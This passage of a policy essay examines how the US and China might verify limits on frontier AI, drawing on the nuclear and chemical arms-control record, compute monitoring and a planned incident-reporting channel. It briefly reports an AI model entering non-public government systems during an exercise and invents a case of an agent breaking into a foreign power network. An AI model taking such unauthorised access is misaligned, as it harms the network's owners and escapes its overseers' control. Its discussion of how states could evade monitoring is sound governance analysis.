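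Nuclear safeguards are much less intrusive for China because it chooses which civilian sites to offer. It signed its agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1988. In 2002 it became the first of the five recognized nuclear powers to bring into force an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information. These safeguards don't apply to its weapons. In the late 2010s China stopped sending the agency voluntary yearly figures on its civilian plutonium.

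The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty affected China's weapons more directly, and China bargained harder over inspection. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, from CISAC, a research center at Stanford University, says that Beijing held firm late in the talks on the possible abuse of on-site inspections and on the requirement that every state capable of testing join before the treaty took effect. China also objected to inspection requests based on another state's own intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV* explains that China thought states with better satellites would use them selectively. The final text allows such intelligence, but an inspection needs the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council, a lower threshold than China had wanted.

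China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996 but has not ratified it. The United States signed the same day, and its Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. China has nevertheless connected monitoring stations to the treaty's worldwide network, most recently one in Kunming in August 2025. The network can reliably detect all but the smallest nuclear test explosions, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024).

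Small nuclear explosions are hard to verify. In early 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test in 2020. China's ambassador called the charge "completely unfounded" and a pretext for new American tests, Newsday reported. The monitoring organization could not confirm the accusation, and The New York Sun's *Treaty Failure Stymies Independent Verification of American Report of Chinese Nuclear Test* notes that the organization lacks tools it would have if the treaty were in force, including on-site inspections. If China was innocent, it would have benefited from being able to invite inspectors under agreed rules.

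For biological weapons, the 2025 white paper calls for a binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism". The United States abandoned talks on such a protocol in 2001, so for years China could support one with little risk of having to accept inspectors. That risk may now be growing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* notes that President Trump and a senior American arms control official have backed using AI to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, and suggests this is possible common ground.

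China has also accepted numerical limits on its military forces. In 1997 it agreed with Russia, a former enemy, and with Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to cap forces within 100 kilometers of their shared borders and to allow inspections. By then the governments were settling their territorial disputes, and the limits did not cover China's nuclear deterrent.

### The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

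American and Chinese experts have come closest to working together on verification in a program between their nuclear weapons laboratories. Prindle (1998), a project manager at Sandia National Laboratories, gives an insider's account in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. The State Department asked for the program in July 1994. The main Chinese partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Government officials supervised but did not take part. Each side contributed its own work, and no American money went to China.

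The largest project was a July 1998 demonstration near Beijing of how to guard and account for nuclear material. The Chinese provided a vault-like room, the material and instruments to measure it, and the Americans brought sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. The year before, 18 Chinese weapons scientists had traveled 28 hours to attend a workshop on export controls. One of the academy's representatives said afterwards that the government "has to listen to us" about which technologies are critical.

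The Chinese side did turn down one proposal, made by the Americans in 1996, for both countries to analyze seismic signals from mining so that monitors would not mistake a mine blast for a nuclear test. The institute that had run China's tests refused because it feared that the data might reveal the power of its past explosions. The fear was reasonable. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) describes earlier American visits to nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities, including its test site. What the visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely.

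Washington ended the program after a House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox alleged in May 1999 that Chinese scientists had used their visits to collect intelligence and to identify Americans worth targeting. In *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, Di Capua (1999) defended the exchanges at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. He wrote that everyone involved had recognized the risk from the start and taken steps to manage it, and that the committee had not discussed those steps.

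Both governments had reason to be suspicious, since scientists who develop verification methods together also learn about each other's weapons. American and Chinese AI researchers who tested models together would face the same problem, and a single espionage scandal could end their work too.

### Three-way talks and the 2024 suspension

In 2019 and 2020 the first Trump administration pressed China to join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia. Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, answered that China would be "happy to participate the next day" if Washington cut its arsenal to China's level. According to The Japan Times (2020), he added that he knew this would not happen.

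China's refusal is easy to understand without any theory of order. Wu (2019), in *Trilateral arms control initiative*, pointed out that China kept its nuclear forces off alert in peacetime, so it had almost no warheads that New START would count. Even in 2025, Rust put the number of deployed Chinese warheads at 24. A shared limit of 1,550 would have encouraged an enormous Chinese buildup, while a limit near China's level would have required the United States and Russia to give up nearly all their deployed warheads.

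Schelling argued in his essay that any single limit tends to favor one side, but that these biases cancel out as negotiators add more measures. China might, for example, accept a cap on its silos in return for one on American missile defenses. Neither government has shown much interest in such a trade.

American and Chinese officials held arms control talks in Washington in November 2023, the first in nearly five years. The Americans wanted to manage competition and reduce nuclear risks, while according to Rust the Chinese emphasized cooperation over competition. On 17 July 2024 China's foreign ministry announced that it was suspending discussions on another round and blamed continued American arms sales to Taiwan.

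Chinese officials have long insisted that nuclear issues belong to the wider relationship, and the suspension is consistent with that. But China gave up little by suspending talks in which the Americans mainly wanted information about its arsenal. The suspension is perhaps less informative than China's decision two months later, in September 2024, to notify the United States before test-firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. China still gave a warning that could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, even though a dispute over Taiwan had stopped the talks. This is mildly encouraging for the incident channel, although the warning was voluntary and China could withhold the next one.

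China has a formal agreement with Russia on missile launch notifications. The two countries' closer relationship is probably part of the reason, but another may be that Russia is not the country whose missile defenses worry Beijing.

Some Chinese experts want more engagement. Jiang (2026), a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes Cold War arms control as a way for the two superpowers both to avert catastrophe and to protect their hegemony. He still wants the United States, Russia and China to set up bilateral talks on nuclear transparency, with emerging technologies on the agenda.

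### Military AI

China sets out its position on military AI in the same white paper of November 2025. It says that people must bear ultimate responsibility and keep weapons under human control, and that it will not join an AI arms race. It wants an international framework centered on the United Nations. The white paper does not say how anyone would check that a weapon was under human control. The Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* finds the same lack of verification commitments in China's arms control policy more generally.

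China has supported only a narrow ban on autonomous weapons. In 2018 it told a UN meeting in Geneva that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined such weapons by a list of features, including that no human is involved at any point in their operation and that they cannot be stopped once started. A drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch would not meet this definition. A 2022 Chinese paper used similar criteria to divide autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones.

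China has been selective about international statements on military AI, none of which is binding.

| Statement | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague summit, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| American-led declaration on military AI and autonomy, 2023 | Did not endorse | Wrote it |
| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Abstained | Voted for |
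| Blueprint for action, Seoul summit, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Pathways to action, A Coruña summit, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Beijing's stated objection to rules written by blocs explains why it did not join the American declaration. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, find that China has campaigned against exclusive blocs in AI since about 2019. The objection does not explain why China abstained at the UN, its preferred forum, or why it endorsed the text from the summit in The Hague but not the one from the next summit, in Seoul. The Seoul text was more detailed and asked for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but Xi accepted that principle in a statement with President Biden two months later. China may have cared more about who sponsored the text than about its content. It may also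 have wanted fewer commitments on a technology its armed forces were adopting quickly. By 2026 the United States was declining such commitments as well.

### When China has accepted intrusive checks

China has accepted intrusive checks from an international body applying common rules, and from neighbors with whom it was settling its main disputes. The inspectors in both cases saw nothing that China needed to hide in order to deter an attack. It has refused, or tried to narrow, checks that might show the United States how many nuclear weapons China has, where they are or how well they work. Sovereignty alone can't explain this difference, because a foreign inspector in a Chinese chemical plant intrudes on Chinese territory as much as one at a missile base.

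The Soviet Union behaved in much the same way. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it rejected an American plan for international inspection. By the early 1970s the two arsenals were roughly equal, and Moscow accepted limits, but only ones that satellites could check. It let American inspectors into its missile bases only after the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted a different relationship with the West. If China follows the same course, a narrower gap in AI could make Beijing readier to discuss limits, but accepting inspectors could take much longer and require a political change.

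Frontier AI resembles both the chemical industry and the nuclear arsenal. Private companies develop it in commercial data centers, mostly for civilian uses, and inspectors could in principle visit those centers under rules that protect trade secrets. But the American and Chinese governments also treat it as a source of national power, and China has far fewer chips. Based on its record, Beijing would be most likely to accept inspectors from an international body who visited American and Chinese data centers on the same terms. It would probably refuse to let American officials count its chips, for the same reasons Fu Cong gave about warheads.

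## Verifying limits on AI development

An inspector whom both governments let into a data center would still have to decide what to examine. At a missile base, the inspector can see the objects that the treaty limits. A limit on frontier AI could apply to five different things:

- chips: how many each country has and who owns them
- data centers: where the chips are, and whether the list of sites is complete
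- training runs: how much computing went into a model, and with what data and code
- model tests: whether a model could help someone make a weapon, for example, or resists shutdown
- deployment: whether the public gets the model that the testers saw, with the same safeguards

### Why models are harder to count than missiles

Inspectors could count chips and data centers much as they count missiles, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy. Deleting it in front of an inspector, unlike destroying a missile, doesn't show that the owner has one fewer. Inspecting the chips doesn't show what they are used for, since the same machines can answer customers' questions one day and train a new model the next.

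Judging whether an AI model is dangerous is harder than finding it. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could tell types of missile apart by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that trained experts can independently confirm such physical measurements, while AI has no comparable method for detecting harm before it happens. Two competent laboratories could test the same model and disagree in good faith about whether it was dangerous.

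Most proposals therefore start from chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) rule out electricity because it has too many other uses, and data and algorithms because they take up too little space. Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes thousands of specialized chips for months. Under their scheme, developers declare what they do with large groups of chips. Inspectors then check whether each declared job happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the known data centers ran any other large jobs, and whether there are any hidden data centers. Anyone trying to cheat will target the weakest check, so the scheme is only about as good as that check.

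The weakest check is probably the search for hidden data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and concluded that this one would fail first as developers learned to do more with fewer chips. They cite estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Researchers using public information have traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but have located only about 15% of the total in particular facilities. Satellites and other methods usually detect a site with the power of about 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, but do much worse with smaller sites. Nobody can rule out that a government has hidden a larger one. These figures come from open research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

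### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, or layers, each of which could in principle support all four checks. Using several layers would protect against the failure of any one.

| Layer | What it observes | What else it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code and data behind a model or its output | Models and training methods, if the protection fails | Early versions exist but are probably not secure enough |
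| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The same, or more if someone hides a spying function in the device | Strongest versions need new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use and other signs of how hard chips are working | A country's computing capacity and how it uses it | Sensors are simple, but the analysis is unsolved |
| Whistleblower programs | What employees know | Trade and state secrets, unless the questions are narrow | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
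| Staff interviews | Whether employees' accounts agree | The same | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can collect | Potentially anything | Already in use |

Features built into the chips would give the clearest view. A chip with "secure boot" runs only approved system software, which could keep a signed record of how the chip was used. "Confidential computing" lets a tester run a test on encrypted data and learn only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. But the chip being monitored also produces the evidence, and each government would have to trust chips made by companies it doesn't control. Manufacturers have mixed security records and usually can't fix a hardware flaw once the chip is made. Replacing 4 million leading chips would cost about $120 billion.

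Separate devices avoid some of these problems because the two governments could design them together, install identical ones in both countries and take apart random samples. To analyze the data, Baker and colleagues suggest small "trusted clusters" of computers. The host country would guard the outside of the building and control what information left it, while the inspecting country supplied and operated the machines inside. Inspectors could use these machines to rerun random pieces of a declared training run and check whether the results matched. They could also compare a data center's power use with the work it had declared. Such measurements have margins of error, so small violations would go unnoticed. Reducing the margins might require a sensor for each of millions of chips.

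The layers of verification that rely on people need the least new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, any of whom might reveal a violation. But a government could keep a secret project smaller than that, and as AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know what a laboratory is doing. The law may be a larger obstacle, because a Chinese engineer who described a secret training run to a foreign inspector could face prosecution for leaking state secrets, and so could an American engineer on a classified project. A whistleblower program would work only if both governments changed their laws to protect whistleblowers and then honored those protections.

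### Access in place of technology

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart 2024), a report from the campaigning institute MIRI, concludes that most of the technology for verifying such agreements is years away, but that physical access can often substitute for it. Inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately, without waiting for chips that securely report their own location.

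Under one of the more promising proposals, inspectors would need access to the building that houses the chips, but not to the code. They would limit how much data could pass in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. A group could still answer users' questions, which requires transferring little data, but it could not usefully join other groups in a large training run, which requires transferring much more.

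*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later MIRI proposal, relies heavily on access for inspectors. It is a full draft of an agreement that the United States and China would lead. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². DeepSeek's R1, from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would apply even to training runs for models that are already old. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At a realistic speed, 16 of these chips would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. The agreement would also restrict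 research on better algorithms, and inspectors would enforce this restriction partly through interviews.

Baker and colleagues' scheme covers only jobs that use thousands of chips, so it would leave out most university laboratories, while the MIRI draft would reach many of them. The difference follows from the agreements' purposes. A rule that developers must test their largest models can ignore small clusters, but a ban meant to last for decades must cover them, because better algorithms would eventually make them dangerous.

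Both governments therefore face a difficult choice between signing an agreement soon and waiting for better verification devices. An agreement signed soon would require on-site inspections, which China has resisted for its nuclear weapons. Better devices would make inspection less intrusive, but AI models would keep improving while engineers developed the devices.

### How likely does detection have to be?

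Checks don't have to catch every violation. Suppose a state that cheats gains G, compared with complying, if nobody notices, and loses L if the other side catches it. If the probability of detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. This is negative, and checking deters the state, when

p > G/(G + L).

If, for illustration, G = 4 and L = 6, the threshold is 40%. The same rule gives the thresholds of 40% and 80% for the hypothetical freeze in the previous section.

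A good relationship lowers the threshold. If exposure would also destroy a relationship worth 6 to the cheat, the total loss rises to 12 and the threshold falls to 4/16, or 25%. This favors relational order, since it implies that friendly states need fewer inspectors. But the effect is very small between hostile states. If the relationship is worth only 1, the threshold is still 36%. Even a valuable relationship makes little difference when the gain from cheating is large enough. If a government believed that secret progress in AI would be worth 54, the threshold would be 90% without the relationship and 82% with it.

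Trust can't replace verification, because a government that cheats loses the relationship only if the other side finds out. If there is no chance of detection, no relationship is valuable enough to deter cheating. Qin Yaqing could reply that a close relationship also reduces the gain from cheating, since friends have less desire to cheat each other. That may well be true of Britain and the United States. But a government can't observe how much its rival wants to cheat, and it would be rash to assume that the rival has little desire to.

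Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind, using invented payoffs that give a detection threshold of about 32%. At the start of the pause, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years it would need less than six. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive, and by month 19 it costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to almost month 32, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

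Gan also finds that a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The Soviet precedent suggests that a narrower gap could make Beijing more willing to negotiate, but it would also give inspectors less time. At the 32% threshold, a government would not gain from cheating on average, but one that cheated anyway would succeed about two-thirds of the time.

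False alarms are a further problem. Suppose a state cheats in 5% of years, and an annual check detects 90% of violations but also raises an alarm in 10% of the years when the state complies. Only about a third of the alarms would be real. A state that treated every alarm as proof of cheating would soon wreck the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest a gradual response, which begins with a request for clarification and could go on to a closer inspection or a temporary shutdown of one data center. A working relationship is probably most useful here, because officials who know each other are more likely to clear up a false alarm before either government acts on it.

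### What Chinese objections would rule out

Writing in the state newspaper China Daily during President Trump's visit in May 2026, Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave an unusually specific account of what China could accept. The main condition in Cai (2026), *Shared safety responsibility*, is reciprocity. Cai rejects any arrangement in which one country sets the rules and the other has to accept inspection. In Cai's view, China could support compatible formats for evaluations, shared terms for risks and exchanges on testing methods. It could not accept one country's own test results as an international standard, or safety evaluation as a pretext for intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering details.

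Cai is a scholar, so this is not an official negotiating position. It is also unclear which inspections Cai would accept. If reciprocity were the only condition, even very intrusive inspections would be allowed, provided American laboratories accepted them too. The passage about audits seems to rule out some intrusive inspections even if they are mutual, though the word "pretext" leaves room for audits with a genuine safety purpose. It is also unclear whether Cai would call a test intrusive if it ran on encrypted weights that no foreigner could read.

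Sovereignty is the objection that most directly limits inspectors. It would probably rule out permanent foreign staff in Chinese data centers, surprise visits that China couldn't refuse and programs under which Chinese citizens report to a foreign government. It would also rule out chips that stop working without a foreign license. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed that exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors. The objection wouldn't rule out satellites or visits that China agreed to.

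If China wanted to protect secrets, it would reject a different set of methods. Network taps, reruns of training and detailed interviews could expose how a laboratory builds its models. Chip counts and power meters expose much less about the models, but they would show how far behind China was in computing. Chinese laboratories risk less from tests of their open-weight models, but their training data and unreleased models are still secret.

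The objection to rules set by one side applies even to verification methods that would be harmless if someone else ran them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to reply to trusted servers. This isn't physically invasive, and the paper suggests that testing such methods on American export controls would prepare them for use in wider agreements. The engineering case is good, but Beijing would have reason to distrust a system first built to keep chips out of China. It might accept the system if Chinese engineers helped design it and it also tracked American chips.

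The objection that an agreement would fix an existing lead concerns what the agreement limits, so better monitoring can't resolve it. Koopmanschap and Barten would track every new chip from the factory and stop production at any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor. They think this is feasible because so few companies matter, among them TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands and three makers of advanced memory. None of the five is from mainland China. Beijing is building its own chip industry to escape this dependence, and could easily see such a rule as another form of export control. Guancha (2026), a Chinese news site, describes a campaign to restrict Chinese technology that began in Trump's first term and has intensified since. To meet the objection, a deal would have to let China's computing capacity grow or compensate China in some other way.

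Some Chinese scholars doubt that the nuclear model suits AI. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, an article on the "trap" of comparing AI with nuclear technology, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) argue that central control of nuclear technology worked because the technology came from a few secret laboratories and had few uses. AI, they argue, spreads through open-source code and has uses almost everywhere. They say nuclear regulators face unequal information, because they know what the danger is but not where it is. With AI, they see a problem of shared ignorance, because neither regulators nor developers can predict the risks.

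This criticism is serious because an inspector can correct unequal information but can't look for a danger nobody has identified. It applies more to tests of models than to a cap on computing, which limits development without anyone having to identify the danger. Su and Jia themselves say that control should target the components that allow the technology to spread rather than the finished product. Chips are the obvious candidate, though Su and Jia don't mention them there.

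In *超越二元论*, Qi Haotian (2025) classifies AI relations between countries by how high a risk is and how easily people can identify it. Easily identified risks tend to be technical, while the others involve complex interactions and slow, indirect effects. Qi warns that countries that judge the same risk differently will also differ in how willing they are to cooperate. On military AI, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) argue in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* that the American drive to put AI into weapons will make those weapons harder to control and less transparent. They see American conduct, rather than Chinese secrecy, as the main obstacle to verification.

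### Why Americans would object to inspection

American companies have more to lose from inspection because their best models are closed. If inspectors learned how to reproduce one, or stole its weights, a lead of a few months could disappear. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement they propose would give up the American lead and could leak sensitive information. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists three things that could defeat an international inspection scheme: American and allied fears of Chinese espionage, general hostility between the United States and China, and China's objections to chip controls.

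Private ownership also makes verification harder. The American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the government to seek a warrant if a plant's owner refuses to admit inspectors, and AI companies would probably want at least as much protection. They also have a good deal of influence in Congress, where, as Baker and colleagues recount, lobbyists have argued that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Chinese officials hear a similar argument, that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

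Some Americans also worry about who writes the rules. Wong (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, warns that a country can strengthen its technological lead by setting standards that others follow. Cai makes a similar complaint about the United States. Together, these complaints suggest that neither side will accept a test the other has written alone, however good it is.

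### Three ways to organize the checking

| Design | Who does the checking | Likely Chinese objection | Likely American objection | Chance of catching a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual inspection | Each country's officials visit the other | A rival would learn how much computing China has | Espionage against closed models | High if access is wide and visits are frequent |
| Neutral body | International staff visit both | Western control of the rules or the staff | Leaks, and Chinese influence over the rules | Moderate, and higher with tips from intelligence agencies |
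| Parallel testing | Each country tests its own models and exchanges results | Few | China's results might be false | Low |

Mutual inspection has the strongest precedent between rivals. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls START, the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons, perhaps the closest existing agreement to a limit on frontier AI. Each government would trust its own inspectors, and the arrangement would be reciprocal. But it exposes more to the rival than other designs do, and it can stop when relations break down. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty in that series, in 2023.

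Governments can also accept inspection in principle but disagree on how much they need. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the number of yearly inspections was what separated Washington and Moscow on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Khrushchev would allow three, and the Americans wanted seven. They settled for a treaty that did not ban underground tests. If each inspection had an independent 10% chance of finding a violation, three would have a 27% chance of finding it and seven a 52% chance. If deterring cheating took a 40% chance of detection, three inspections would have been too few, and a compromise of five, with a 41% chance, would have been just enough.

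A neutral body fits China's record better, since China has accepted hundreds of visits from international chemical weapons inspectors. A country under inspection is also more likely to believe that a third party is there to check compliance rather than to steal. But a new organization would take time to build and would lack the intelligence services of a major power. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from its members. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. The neutral body could also limit the scope of its visits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests inspecting only the largest clusters and opening randomly chosen racks to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment.

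Parallel testing avoids nearly all the Chinese objections and is close to what Cai says China can support. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has proposed something similar, with technical exchanges on evaluation and joint or parallel exercises. Agreed methods make honest results comparable, but a government could still hide a dangerous model by reporting a false result or leaving the model out.

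The two countries could reduce this problem by starting with a model that both can examine. If American and Chinese testers each evaluated the same open-weight model and got different results, they could find out why before anything important depended on the results. American testers could then check China's reports on its other open models. Chinese testers couldn't do the same for closed American models unless the companies let them query those models, which the companies could allow without handing over the weights. Without such access, the exchange would fail Cai's test of reciprocity.

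None of this would verify a limit on training, since unreleased models would stay hidden. Verifying a limit would require a neutral body, mutual inspection, or a mixture like the one in the MIRI draft, where a joint technical body works alongside separate American and Chinese efforts. The two governments could develop the equipment before accepting any limit. For instance, they could test a jointly designed power sensor at a data center in a third country, where neither would have to expose its own models. They would still have to protect the engineers from the suspicion of spying that ended the nuclear laboratories' exchanges in 1999.

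## Sharing warnings, costs and benefits

Reliable equipment for checking a limit on AI could take years to build, but governments can share some of the risks of AI without it. Risk-sharing can mean passing on warnings, which causes the sender some embarrassment and may reveal a secret. It can mean dividing the time and money that caution takes, so governments have to settle who will slow down and who will pay. It can also mean compensating countries that would otherwise lose from a deal, for example with chips. So far the United States and China have agreed only to pass on warnings.

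### The terms of the incident channel

The two governments published separate texts after their September 2026 summit, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
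| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text kept "AI". Unless the two terms mean the same thing, this difference could help a government avoid an embarrassing report. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, so the government could say that the system involved was only ordinary AI.

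Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described the channel in two ways. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that when he proposed it on 20 September, he spoke of incidents that could threaten national security. In his speech of 10 November, summarized in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he said either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. "Serious" is probably broader than a threat to national security, but the November version is narrower in covering only a country's own models. If a criminal in a third country attacked an American hospital with a modified version of Kimi, it is unclear whether Beijing would owe Washington a warning, or would even know about the attack.

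Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the channel. Trump told the regional summit there that the United States opposed global rules that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The omission from Xinhua's account doesn't mean that the plan has lapsed, since short official accounts leave out much of what was discussed. But two months after agreeing to the channel, neither government had publicly explained how it would work.

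### Thresholds, staff and response

The two governments have not said which incidents they will report. *Incident reporting* proposes a US-China system that would cover any disruption of critical infrastructure lasting more than an hour. Officials could apply that rule easily, but it would miss an agent that copied files for weeks without disrupting anything. A much lower threshold would bury serious warnings among trivial ones.

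The governments may also disagree about which kinds of incident matter. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues visited Shanghai's AI conference in July and judged in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that Chinese officials were more likely to cooperate on the misuse of AI in hacking, biology or chemistry than on loss of control. A channel limited to misuse would leave out accidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

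Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that the existing hotlines between the two countries lack experts who can judge how significant an AI incident is, and notes that the military telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. A 2024 article in Lawfare suggested that the two countries could agree to discuss AI incidents on those hotlines instead of setting up a new one. That would be quicker to arrange, but would leave both problems unsolved.

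The hotlines have also failed in crises. Chinese officials did not answer after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. According to Logogram, China also did not use the military link when Nancy Pelosi, then House speaker, visited Taiwan in 2022, or during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States.

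In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, modeled partly on the two countries' talks about safety at sea. These would let the staff on both sides get to know each other before a crisis. But China canceled the maritime talks too after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as cited by EconoTimes, that the two countries also have no common understanding of how to respond to an alert, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Graylin and colleagues heard a possible solution in Shanghai: copying the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. That agreement gave American and Soviet ships common signals and rules for maneuvering near each other, though both navies expected to remain adversaries. An AI version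 would contain a shared list of incident types, a standard reporting form and rules for deciding which reports are urgent.

### A worked case: an agent in a foreign network

EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. In a similar but invented case, an American laboratory is training an agent on hacking exercises, and an error leaves the exercise connected to the internet. The agent enters the network of a Chinese electricity company. Engineers notice three days later and shut the agent down.

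The laboratory has to tell the American government, which has to tell the Chinese government, which has to tell the electricity company. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies are missing from the plan, so even the first step is uncertain. *Incident reporting* proposes a 48-hour deadline and a short summary covering the nature of the failure, its effects, whether the developer has contained it and what will happen next. The summary would include a model card, which describes a model's abilities and limits.

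The electricity company would need more practical facts, such as which machines the agent entered and when, which passwords it took, what it left behind and whether any copy is still running. None of this requires disclosing the model's weights or training data. The hardest thing to disclose would be the software flaw that let the agent in. The company needs to know about the flaw to repair it, but American power companies may use the same software, and American intelligence agencies may want to exploit the flaw. Sharing the model card would also be difficult if the laboratory has not announced the model.

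To Chinese investigators, the intrusion would look much like an American cyberattack. The network records would show what the agent did but not whether anyone had ordered it. Suppose the investigators initially think that 10% of such intrusions are accidents. They expect Washington to send a warning within two days after 80% of accidents, and also after 5% of deliberate attacks, as a cover story. Once a warning arrives, the chance that the intrusion was an accident is

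(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%.

If no warning arrives, the chance of an accident falls from 10% to about 2%. A working channel therefore makes silence more suspicious. In this case the laboratory noticed nothing for three days, so the investigators would already have taken the silence as evidence of an attack. Starting the deadline when the laboratory discovered the problem would be fairer, but China would have to trust the laboratory about when that was. Even occasional false warnings would also make the channel much less informative. If Washington sent them after 20% of its deliberate attacks, a warning would raise the chance of an accident to only 31%.

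Washington might still stay silent. An admission would embarrass the laboratory, reveal what its agents can do and invite retaliation, while the Chinese company might never notice the intrusion. If admitting the accident does a government 2 units of harm and getting caught hiding it does 10, a self-interested government will report only when it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 20%. *Incident reporting* recommends that reports be voluntary, confidential and free of punishment, which would make admission less harmful. But confidentiality would hide the accident from other countries whose networks the same agent may have entered.

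Beijing has its own reasons to stay silent. Confirming the intrusion would reveal what its monitors can detect. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, probably with their government's knowledge. China called the charge groundless. After that exchange, officials in Beijing would hesitate to admit that a Chinese agent had entered an American network, because they would expect Washington to use the admission against them.

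### Who should bear the cost of caution

"Common but differentiated responsibilities" is a principle of the 1992 United Nations climate convention. Under this principle, every country has a duty to protect the climate, but developed countries should take the lead. Its supporters usually argue that rich countries caused most of the problem, that they can better afford to solve it, and that poor countries still need to develop.

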